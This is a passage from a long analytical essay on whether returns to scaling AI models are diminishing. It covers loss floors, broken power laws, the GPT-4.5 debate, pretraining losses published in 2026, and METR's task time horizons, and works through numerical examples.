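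L₀ also isn't a fixed property of a task. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate without making it better at predicting web text, which moves the S-curve. Researchers often measure the loss on a task's answers alone, and that loss has its own floor. The floor can be zero if a question has only one correct answer and one way to write it.

### Sudden learning beneath a smooth curve

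Near the floor, a model may still be learning a fair amount even though its average loss changes very little. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think so. The study tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed test set across more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text.

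For most of these tokens, the loss stayed high, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then settled at a lower level. Each token's loss dropped at about the same point in separate runs, so the timing depended mainly on the token and its context. Many of the drops came early, and progressively fewer came later. Wang and colleagues closely reproduced the smooth decline in average loss by combining this distribution of timings with one typical shape for the drop. The same held when they varied the amount of data or the model size instead of the length of training.

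A small change in the average can therefore hide large changes in a few places. If the loss on two tokens in every thousand falls from 5 to nearly zero, the average falls by only 0.01. But the probability the model gives to the right answer for those two tokens rises from 0.7% to nearly 100%. If they are the result of a calculation or the name of a disease, the improvement could matter a lot.

On the other hand, the tokens learned late might be trivial. Wang and colleagues measured when models learn tokens, which doesn't establish that the late ones are more useful. Returns still diminish in their results, because fewer tokens remain to be learned as training goes on. Some tokens stayed unlearned throughout, and we can't tell from the experiments whether these are unpredictable or a better model could learn them.

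### Is a floor on loss a ceiling on ability?

The best argument that it is comes from Majumdar, and concerns tasks whose instructions leave out something the answer depends on. He defines a reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone reads the request, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the request removes. If there are 10 bits of uncertainty about the speech a customer wants and the request removes 6, the ceiling is 6/10, or 0.6. The request is all a model has to work from, so a larger model can't recover the other 4 bits.

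Majumdar divides the missing information into two parts. The first part exists and could be given to the model, such as the customer's earlier speeches. If those speeches supplied 3 more bits, the ceiling would rise to 0.9. The second part depends on taste or mood and has no settled answer, so nothing can supply it.

As evidence, he compares the best scores on published tests. On most writing tests, the leading models score about the same, well below the maximum. On maths tests where the leading models also score about the same, the best scores are nearly perfect. This contrast fits his theory, but similar scores may only mean that developers use similar methods, and the models could all still improve together.

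The argument is weaker for tasks with checkable answers, as Majumdar accepts. A programmer can name a variable "total" or "sum", and a model can't reliably predict which. That uncertainty adds to the floor, but a program with either name can pass every test. A fully specified coding task therefore has a ceiling of 1 when scored by whether the program works. The same goes for a proof, which can be correctly worded in many ways. For these tasks, the floor limits how well a model can predict someone else's text, which is a different skill from solving the problem.

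There is also no reason to think that a model at the true floor would be weak, since it would predict everything in the text that can be predicted from the preceding words. Predicting a proof from the theorem stated before it, or a result from the measurements listed before it, would require doing much of the mathematics. People fall well short of this, so the entropy of text could be a real limit on prediction and still lie far beyond human ability. A fitted floor gives less assurance because it may include patterns that the models can't learn, and a hard task could depend on some of them.

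## Breaks: results worse than the law predicts

A break is a failure of the scaling law itself, unlike a floor or a bottleneck. Results are worse than the law fitted to earlier models predicts, and later results stay worse than predicted.

In a short blog post, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, the writer Gwern argues that people who announce diminishing returns should mean that results are worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws. Returns on a power law diminish from the first unit of compute, so diminishing returns in the ordinary sense are not news.

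People more often ask whether the latest model improved less than the one before, which is a different test. Take a power law with an exponent of 0.05, no floor and a starting loss of 1. Two tenfold increases in compute cut the loss by 0.109 and then by 0.097. The second cut is smaller, as the law predicts. Suppose the next model uses 100 times as much compute as the last and cuts the loss by 15%. The law predicted 20.6%, but the popular test would miss the shortfall that Gwern's test detects, because this is still the largest cut so far.

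### Curves that bend

Zhao and Ren describe the power law as the middle part of a longer curve. With very little data, a model can only make a crude best guess, and adding a bit more data hardly helps. With more data, the loss falls as a power law, until the curve flattens near the floor. An exponent measured in the middle part doesn't apply to either end.

Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula in 2022 for curves that change slope along the way, called smoothly broken power laws. With a single bend, it reads

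L(x) = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the input, a is the floor, b sets the scale, d is the point where the curve bends and f determines how gradual the bend is. Well below d, the large bracket is close to 1 and the excess loss falls with exponent c₀. Well above d, it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. "Broken" is a technical term here and covers bends in either direction. If c₁ is negative, the curve becomes shallower and returns are worse than the earlier runs suggested, while a positive c₁ makes the curve steeper and returns better.

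Another way to get a bend is to add two power laws together. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, fitted the formula

L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

to transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. (The letters b and f have new meanings here.) If b and e are both positive, the term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the term with the smaller exponent gradually takes over. The curve can only become shallower. If the two terms start out equal, with exponents of 0.3 and 0.05, the first tenfold increase in compute cuts the excess loss by 30%, the fourth by 17% and the sixth by 13%. The cut eventually settles at 10.9%.

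Chinchilla's formula produces a sum of this kind whenever a developer sticks to 20 tokens per parameter. Model size and data then both grow as the square root of compute, so their exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 become 0.17 and 0.14. These are so close that the bend is hard to see. If the exponents were further apart, a single power law fitted to small runs would predict better results than the large runs achieved, but a fit with both terms would predict them correctly. A break is always a departure from a particular fitted law, and a better law might have predicted the same results.

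The experiments by Ferbach and colleagues also show that the training method can change the shape of a scaling curve. They compared optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. The standard optimiser, AdamW, needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as their new one to reach the same loss, and the new one's advantage persisted or grew in larger models. Two other optimisers also beat AdamW, but their advantage shrank with scale. A developer who tested one of those two on small models and assumed its advantage would last would get a worse result than expected from the large run.

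A loss curve can also bend within a single training run, and people watching it flatten may mistake the bend for a break. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) call this loss deceleration in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They found that improvement abruptly slows early in training, after roughly 4,000 to 6,000 steps. On a log-log chart, the loss follows one straight line and then a shallower one.

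They attribute the slowdown to conflict between examples. An adjustment that improves predictions for some tokens worsens them for others, and the two effects largely cancel. Around the slowdown, the cancelled share rose from about 50% to 95%, which alone would cut net progress tenfold. The average size of the changes on individual tokens fell by a factor of only 1.5.

A scaling law uses only the final loss of each run, so every run's loss curve can bend without bending the trend across runs. Every model in the study decelerated, but larger models generally did so at a lower loss and then improved faster. After the bend, doubling the training steps cut the loss by 0.9% for a 14-million-parameter model and by 3.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Mircea and colleagues think this partly explains why larger models end up with a lower loss, so the deceleration helps explain the scaling law and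 isn't evidence against it.

### A cut of 8% where the law predicts 10.9%

Suppose a developer's earlier models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. The next model uses ten times as much compute, so its loss should fall by 10.9%, from 1 to 0.891. Instead, it falls by only 8%, to 0.920. The exponent over that step is −log₁₀(0.92), or about 0.036.

The loss is 3.2% higher than the forecast. Under the old law, an 8% cut takes only 5.3 times as much compute, so the developer has in effect wasted nearly half of the run. That is a big loss of money, but one result can't reveal its cause. Here are three possible futures:

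| Tenfold steps | Old law | One faulty run | Every new run wastes the same share | The exponent has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| 2 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.846 |
| 3 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.731 | 0.779 |

After the first step, the three cases look the same. If the run was faulty and the developer fixes the problem, the next model returns to the old line, so there was no break. If every new run wastes nearly half its compute, the shortfall lasts, but each further tenfold step still cuts the loss by 10.9%. If the exponent has changed, the gap keeps widening, and after three steps the loss is 10% above the forecast. Most people who talk about a wall in scaling fear this last case.

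One would also need to check the forecast before calling the 8% a break. An outsider who assumed a tenfold increase in compute when the developer had used only 5.3 times as much would see a shortfall that didn't exist. The forecast depends equally on the formula. The refit of Chinchilla's law by Besiroglu and colleagues includes a floor, so it predicts a cut of only 7.1% between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. An 8% cut would be better than that forecast.

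A small error in the exponent matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. If the true exponent is 0.045 instead of 0.05, a forecast one tenfold step ahead is 1.2% too low, and a forecast three steps ahead is 3.5% too low, which is enough to explain the whole 3.2% shortfall. Before a developer commits a large budget based on a fit, Zhao and Ren recommend leaving some of the trial sizes out of the fit to see whether the curve predicts their results. They also recommend repeating runs from different random starting points to measure how much the loss varies by chance. A shortfall of 3.2% may be luck if repeated runs differ by 3%, but it needs another explanation if they differ by only 0.3%.

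A large run can also do worse than predicted because its data was worse than the small runs' data, its settings didn't suit its size, or its code had bugs. The developer can check for all of these, but outsiders usually can't.

### Orion, which became GPT-4.5

In November 2024, The Information reported that the models underlying products like ChatGPT seemed to be improving more slowly. Its main example was Orion, a large model OpenAI was then preparing. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* quotes the main claims. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It might not be better at coding at all. Employees and researchers blamed a shortage of good text, and said that training on text generated by other models had made Orion too similar to those models.

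*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, added that Orion had matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training, and that staff at Google and Anthropic had described similar disappointments. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* concluded that language models seemed to have "hit a ceiling".

These reports compared Orion with what people had hoped for and with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The second comparison is unfair unless it accounts for compute. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Orion used about ten times as much as GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.05, the law predicts a 19% cut in loss for the first step and 10.9% for the second. Orion's increase in compute was just over half as large in orders of magnitude, so people should have expected a much smaller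 gain even if the law held exactly.

The detail about the first quarter of training is also less bad than it sounds. At that point Orion had used about 2.5 times GPT-4's total compute, and the rest of the run could only multiply this by four, which cuts the loss by 6.7% under the same law. Orion needed more compute than GPT-4 to match it, but this is expected because models look worse partway through their training schedule.

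OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On launch day, Alex Kantrowitz asked its chief research officer, Mark Chen, whether returns had begun to tail off, and Chen answered that OpenAI was "seeing the same returns" (*GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*, 2025). He said the company uses all its earlier models to project how the next should perform, and that GPT-4.5 performed as projected for a further order of magnitude. He said this was also why it was named GPT-4.5.

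Chen applied the right test, the one Gwern asks for, but he had a product to launch and gave neither the forecast nor the result. He also spoke of performance in general instead of loss, and said such projections allow for gains in efficiency as well as compute. GPT-4.5 could therefore have matched the forecast even if the return on compute had worsened, provided better methods made up for it.

OpenAI's researchers also discussed the training in a recorded talk. In passages transcribed in Glenn Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, one researcher names two defining features of GPT models: OpenAI can predict their test loss, and lower loss means greater intelligence in ways that are hard to pin down. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the talk, the researchers expect scaling laws to continue for a long time. These remarks are about GPT models in general and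 don't compare GPT-4.5's predicted loss with the loss it reached.

The talk also gives reasons why even OpenAI might have found a clean comparison difficult. The team changed its methods during the run, and some changes helped more than expected. A rare bug in PyTorch, the software library it used, caused several seemingly unrelated problems until an engineer found it. For some kinds of data, the team was now short of text instead of compute, so a data bottleneck could have caused part of any shortfall.

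Users, of course, were judging a product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compared it with GPT-4o, the company's smaller general-purpose model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| Science (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| Maths (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

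GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests, and human testers preferred its answers in 57% to 63% of comparisons. But o3-mini was far ahead in maths and coding, and GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, according to Fortune (2025). Lockwood called it a nail in the coffin for scaling laws, arguing that nobody cared about the model and that Altman had stopped talking about imminent superintelligence. That is evidence about the model's reception, and a model can disappoint its buyers even when its loss matches the prediction.

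In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow blames the disappointment mainly on the many models OpenAI had released since GPT-4. Users compared GPT-4.5 with the latest of these, which already included two years of other improvements, so they couldn't see what ten times the compute had added. To estimate that, tmychow fitted a trend between pretraining compute and test scores for eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5 scored as well as the extrapolated trend predicted, and possibly better.

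This is the nearest thing to an outside test, and it showed no shortfall, but it isn't strong evidence that the law held. GPT-4.5 came out later than the Llama models and may have had better post-training, which would raise its scores without lowering its pretraining loss. One of the blog's readers made much the same objection, saying it is hard to know without access to the base models.

The public evidence on Orion doesn't establish a break, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. It does show that pretraining at this scale had become a worse investment than the alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and explains that OpenAI chose to scale the later stages of training because they offered better marginal returns. OpenAI could have made that choice even if pretraining was still improving as the scaling law predicts.

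### Losses published in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), as a step towards shared safety standards. Such figures had been missing until then. The losses, which he calls log-perplexity, are measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models haven't seen in training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

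In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining had not stalled, and said he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

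Only that second plot could test a scaling law, because a chart by date also bends when the inputs change. LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the inputs did change. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. That would produce a long shallow stretch followed by a steep one without any change in the law. The shallow stretch, which many people had taken for a wall, would then have been partly a slowdown in inputs. The explanation fits the timing, but gw presents it as the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim proof.

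The dates are weak evidence of whether the law held, as a rough calculation shows. OpenAI's researchers described a convention in which a full version number stands for a hundredfold increase in compute, so half a version is about tenfold. If GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was such a step, a tenfold increase cut the loss on this code by 8%. If the loss has no floor, getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 2.1 more such steps, or 140 times as much effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which would supply that increase in about three years, roughly the time since GPT-4. On these assumptions, the law held. But if algorithms also doubled the value of compute every year, the loss should already have reached about 0.70, and 0.76 is worse than the law predicts.

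Anthropic followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, published the company's own losses by date. They fall too, and Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that an unreleased model from November reached a much lower loss. It also reports that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less. By tmychow's estimate, GPT-4.5 had used about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

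If newer models do better with less compute, much of the improvement must come from better methods and data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured both contributions in small models trained with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Models from different years therefore belong on different scaling curves. A laboratory could have a real break on every curve and hide it by moving to a better one each year.

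To test for a break, a developer has to hold the method fixed and vary the compute. The AI company Magic published a series of this kind in September, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). These are its losses in bits per byte on three kinds of text that it had kept out of training:

| Run, by labelled compute (FLOP) | Private code | Research papers | Maths reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
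| 10²² | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

This looks like a break at first. On code, the first two steps cut the loss by 9.8% and 9.0%, but the last cut it by only 4.0%. A power law with a floor that passes through the first three code losses predicts 0.185 for the fourth. The actual loss is 4.7% higher than predicted on code and 7% higher on research papers.

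But the labels may be rounded. Magic writes that the run that matched the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro used about half as much compute as GPT-3, or roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This was apparently the third run. Magic describes the last step as a tenfold increase in compute, but the costs it gives, about $0.5 million and $4 million, differ by a factor of eight. If the third run used 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the fourth used eight times that, and the first two match their labels, the shortfall shrinks to 1.6% on code and about 2% on research papers. Rounding in the published losses could explain most of the remaining shortfall on code.

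The maths losses are harder to explain away. They fell faster on the second step than on the first, which a power law with a floor can't produce from equal steps. They are also still about 4% higher than predicted after the same correction. The excess could be a real flattening, a flaw in the largest run or a mistake in the assumed compute. Magic says it will keep scaling, and a fifth run with the same method would help distinguish these explanations.

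## Whether returns diminish depends on what is measured

OpenAI's loss on its own code fell by about 16% between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The improvement between these two models sounds modest when described by loss, but not when described by the mathematics. Whether returns are falling therefore depends on which output is measured, as well as which input. The choice between loss and 1/loss has already changed the answer once, but both are technical scales. The choice matters more when one scale is close to something people want, such as the amount of work a model can finish.

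### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests made up of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting this to one half and solving for t gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

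H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Task length at 50% success | Steps gained per 0.1 point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | |
| 99% | 69 | 3.5 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 14 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 139 |

When errors are rare, the task length H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. Raising a score from 99% to 99.5% therefore lets the model finish tasks twice as long, even though the score itself looks like the flat top of an S-curve. Unlike the score, task length has no maximum.

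The same formula implies that if task length doubles at regular intervals, starting from a single step, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The gains shrink from 21 points to 13, 8 and 4, so exponential growth in task length corresponds to diminishing gains in accuracy per step.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If p is fixed, a long enough task will almost certainly fail, but Sinha and colleagues let p rise.

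However, neither version includes compute. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and halves each time compute quadruples. With 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of compute, the model can complete tasks of 69, 138, 277 and 554 steps. Developer A's score followed the same pattern, doubling each time compute quadrupled. The gain per added unit of compute still falls, from an average of 23 steps over the first quadrupling to 12 over the second and 6 over the third. It would rise only if doubling compute cut the error rate by more than half. In a power law, that requires an exponent above 1, and the exponents for loss in earlier sections were all far below that. The error rate on a task need not follow the same exponent as the loss, but compounding alone doesn't turn falling returns to compute into rising ones.

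### The running-sum experiment

To see how long models can sustain a task in practice, Sinha and colleagues designed one that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without reasoning first.

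All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance wouldn't have fallen to 50% until about turn 69. Larger models went longer without an error, and the improvement didn't seem to shrink as models grew. The team had at most four sizes from each family, so they didn't try to fit a scaling law.

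They infer from the first-turn scores that the models were equally good at a single step and differed only in how well they stayed accurate over many steps. That inference is a little too strong. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires a lookup but no real addition, and the larger models may have been better at the full step, which requires both.

A second experiment measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while being correct at least 80% of the time. Without writing out any reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't manage more than six. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, passed 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These figures aren't comparable with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns, because the set-up and the required success rate differ.

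If errors came at a constant rate, Claude 4 Sonnet would make one error in about 1,900 steps and GPT-5 one in about 9,800, which are accuracies of 99.95% and 99.99%. The two models would have scored the same on almost any test of single steps, although GPT-5 could handle a task five times as long.

But the error rate isn't constant. Accuracy on individual turns fell over the course of the task, and Sinha and colleagues found two reasons by editing the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as they inserted more. They call this second effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion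 parameters largely overcame the effect of length over 100 turns but were still prone to self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Self-conditioning can't shorten H, because the formula counts a task as failed at the first mistake, and until then the model has no mistakes to imitate. It still matters in real work, where people and models can often repair a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely. The effect of length does shorten H, and it can also eliminate the compounding. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The chance of success then drops below half at step 29 instead of step 69. Halving the starting error rate to 0.5% moves that point only to step 33, unless the better model's error rate also rises more slowly.

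Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks, where the number and difficulty of the steps depend on the plan.

### METR's time horizon

Real tasks don't come in equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take people. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for the tasks it completes with 50% success. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task several times. As METR (2026) sets out, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is modelled as

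P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. At t = h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty and not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people do.

The running-sum formula doesn't describe these results well. With a constant error rate, the task length at 80% success would be about a third of the length at 50%. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. The gap is wider because a model can do some tasks and not others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks roughly as long as GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons therefore grow partly because models learn to do new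 things, not only because they make errors less often.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including by counting failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A 10% change in either direction from a doubling time of 3.6 months would mean the horizons grow 8- to 13-fold a year. METR may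 also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the growth rate, but the analysis couldn't test for this bias.

A model's measured horizon depends heavily on the fitted curve. When METR's analyst altered Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, which moved its midpoint to a longer task length. Recent models also pass most of the tasks in METR's older suite, so few are left to locate the midpoint. The newer suite has longer tasks, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the suite's human completion times are estimates. METR found that about a fifth of such estimates in the older suite were wrong by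 more than a factor of four.

Hours of human time may also be an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty changes with task length. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rises fairly steadily with each doubling of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the growth in horizons between 2 and 30 minutes came from the choice of scale. Leading models passed that range some time ago, so this can't explain the recent pace of growth.

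### Time horizons against compute

If the horizon grows by a factor of m each year and an input grows by a factor of g, the horizon is proportional to the input raised to the power ln m / ln g. When this exponent is above 1, each added unit of the input goes with a bigger gain than the one before, and when it is below 1, with a smaller gain. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and effective compute perhaps ten- to thirtyfold.

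| Doubling time of the horizon | Yearly growth | Power of training compute (5-fold) | Power of effective compute (10-fold) | Power of effective compute (30-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

At the older pace, the horizon grew more slowly than training compute, so returns were falling on this scale too. At the newer pace, it has grown faster. Loss could still have followed an ordinary power law with a small exponent over the same period. Returns to training compute would then be falling when measured by loss and rising when measured by hours of human work.

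These powers are ratios of growth rates, however, so they don't isolate the effect of compute. Better algorithms, longer reasoning before each answer and better tools have also raised the horizon. METR runs each model in a program that gives it tools, and chooses the program to suit the model. If training compute accounted for only half of the horizon's growth on a logarithmic scale, its power would be 0.72 instead of 1.44, and returns would again be diminishing. Even the comparison with effective compute leaves out tools and the compute used to produce answers. To isolate the return on training compute, METR would need a series of models trained by one method at different scales, all tested with the same tools and reasoning limits.

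The trend in the length of task a model can complete does not show whether returns are falling on that measure. It does show that a small improvement in loss or test scores does not necessarily mean a small improvement in task length.

### Tasks inside AI companies

Measuring models on real work might give a different result from METR's scale, whose tasks are self-contained and mostly have results that a program can check. Employees at AI companies assign models messier work. The writer and investor Ramez Naam compared the two kinds of task in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He estimates that horizons at 80% success based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

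Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest. If that continued, the same models and compute could show rising returns on METR's tasks and falling returns on OpenAI's own.

However, he obtained his long horizons by converting scores on Epoch AI's capability index into hours; METR did not measure them. The internal figures are also sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the assigned tasks at every length are impossible, even a perfect model has no 80% horizon.

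The required success rate matters a lot here too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. For tasks of that kind, the horizon at 50% success would be hours instead of minutes. The same agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. A company that mainly needs the checks would judge the return on a better model very differently from one that mainly needs the code.

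### The value of rising intelligence

A company deciding how much to spend would naturally measure returns in money. Altman's "log of the resources" rule implies that intelligence is expensive to increase, but in *Three Observations* he adds that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

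If intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, so that every tenfold increase in compute adds one point of intelligence, then value per unit of compute may rise or fall, depending on how much each point multiplies the value.

| Each point multiplies value by | Value at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute | Value per added unit at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 5, 25, 125 | 0.44, 0.22, 0.11 |
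| 10 | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 20 | 1, 20, 400, 8,000 | 2.1, 4.2, 8.4 |

Value grows exponentially with intelligence in all three rows, but the returns to compute still diminish in the first row because the compute required also grows exponentially, and faster than value does. This may be why Altman describes the growth in value as "super-exponential". If value grows faster than any exponential, each additional point of intelligence must eventually multiply it by more than ten, and from then on the returns to compute rise.

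Altman gives no measurements for this claim, and it would be hard to test without a unit of intelligence. He does give an example that suggests how it could be true. He asks readers to imagine a million copies of a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. A model slightly below that level might need so much supervision that nobody would use it, while one slightly above it could do the work of a whole industry. That would make value jump at one threshold, but super-exponential growth requires a series of such jumps, each larger than the last.

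In his Forethought essay, Ord calls fast-growing financial returns only "entirely possible". If returns rose faster than the resources invested, each extra dollar would earn more than the last. Ord notes that this would explain why the industry has a few companies that each invest as much as they can. But a high cost of entry would also keep the number of companies small, and companies may be investing in the hope of high returns that will never come.

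He adds a condition that Altman leaves out. If each generation of models earns enough to pay for training the next, a company can keep scaling until it runs short of something money can't quickly buy, such as power, chips or data. Returns could be falling the whole time, as long as revenue keeps up with costs.

What a company earns can also differ greatly from what its models are worth to society. Altman reports that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Cheaper models may create far more value for users while the company earns less per task. Anyone who uses a claim about "economic value" to justify an investment must first specify whose value they mean.

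### Choosing a scale for a reason

An obvious objection is that a rising curve that flattens on one scale can always be made to take off on another. Suppose four models, each trained with ten times as much compute as the one before, score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Replacing each score s with 100^s gives 100, 10,000, 1 million and 100 million, so returns to compute rise sharply. Taking the logarithm of s instead makes even the gain per tenfold step shrink. The models and their order are the same on every scale, so someone could announce either an explosion or a plateau by choosing the scale.

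The objection defeats any argument that rests only on the shape of a curve, including the argument that returns are poor because the loss falls slowly. But some scales are still more useful than others. On a useful scale, equal differences matter equally to somebody. A company's second million dollars of revenue is worth about as much as its first, and a second hour saved is usually worth about as much as the first. There is no similar reason to treat equal differences in loss, or in 1/loss, as equally important.

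The number of steps in a running sum is a poor measure by this standard, since a spreadsheet can add up 2,000 numbers. The time horizon is better, but it measures how difficult a task is in hours, not how many hours of work get done. METR stresses that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. The same applies to the running sum, which several people could split between them.

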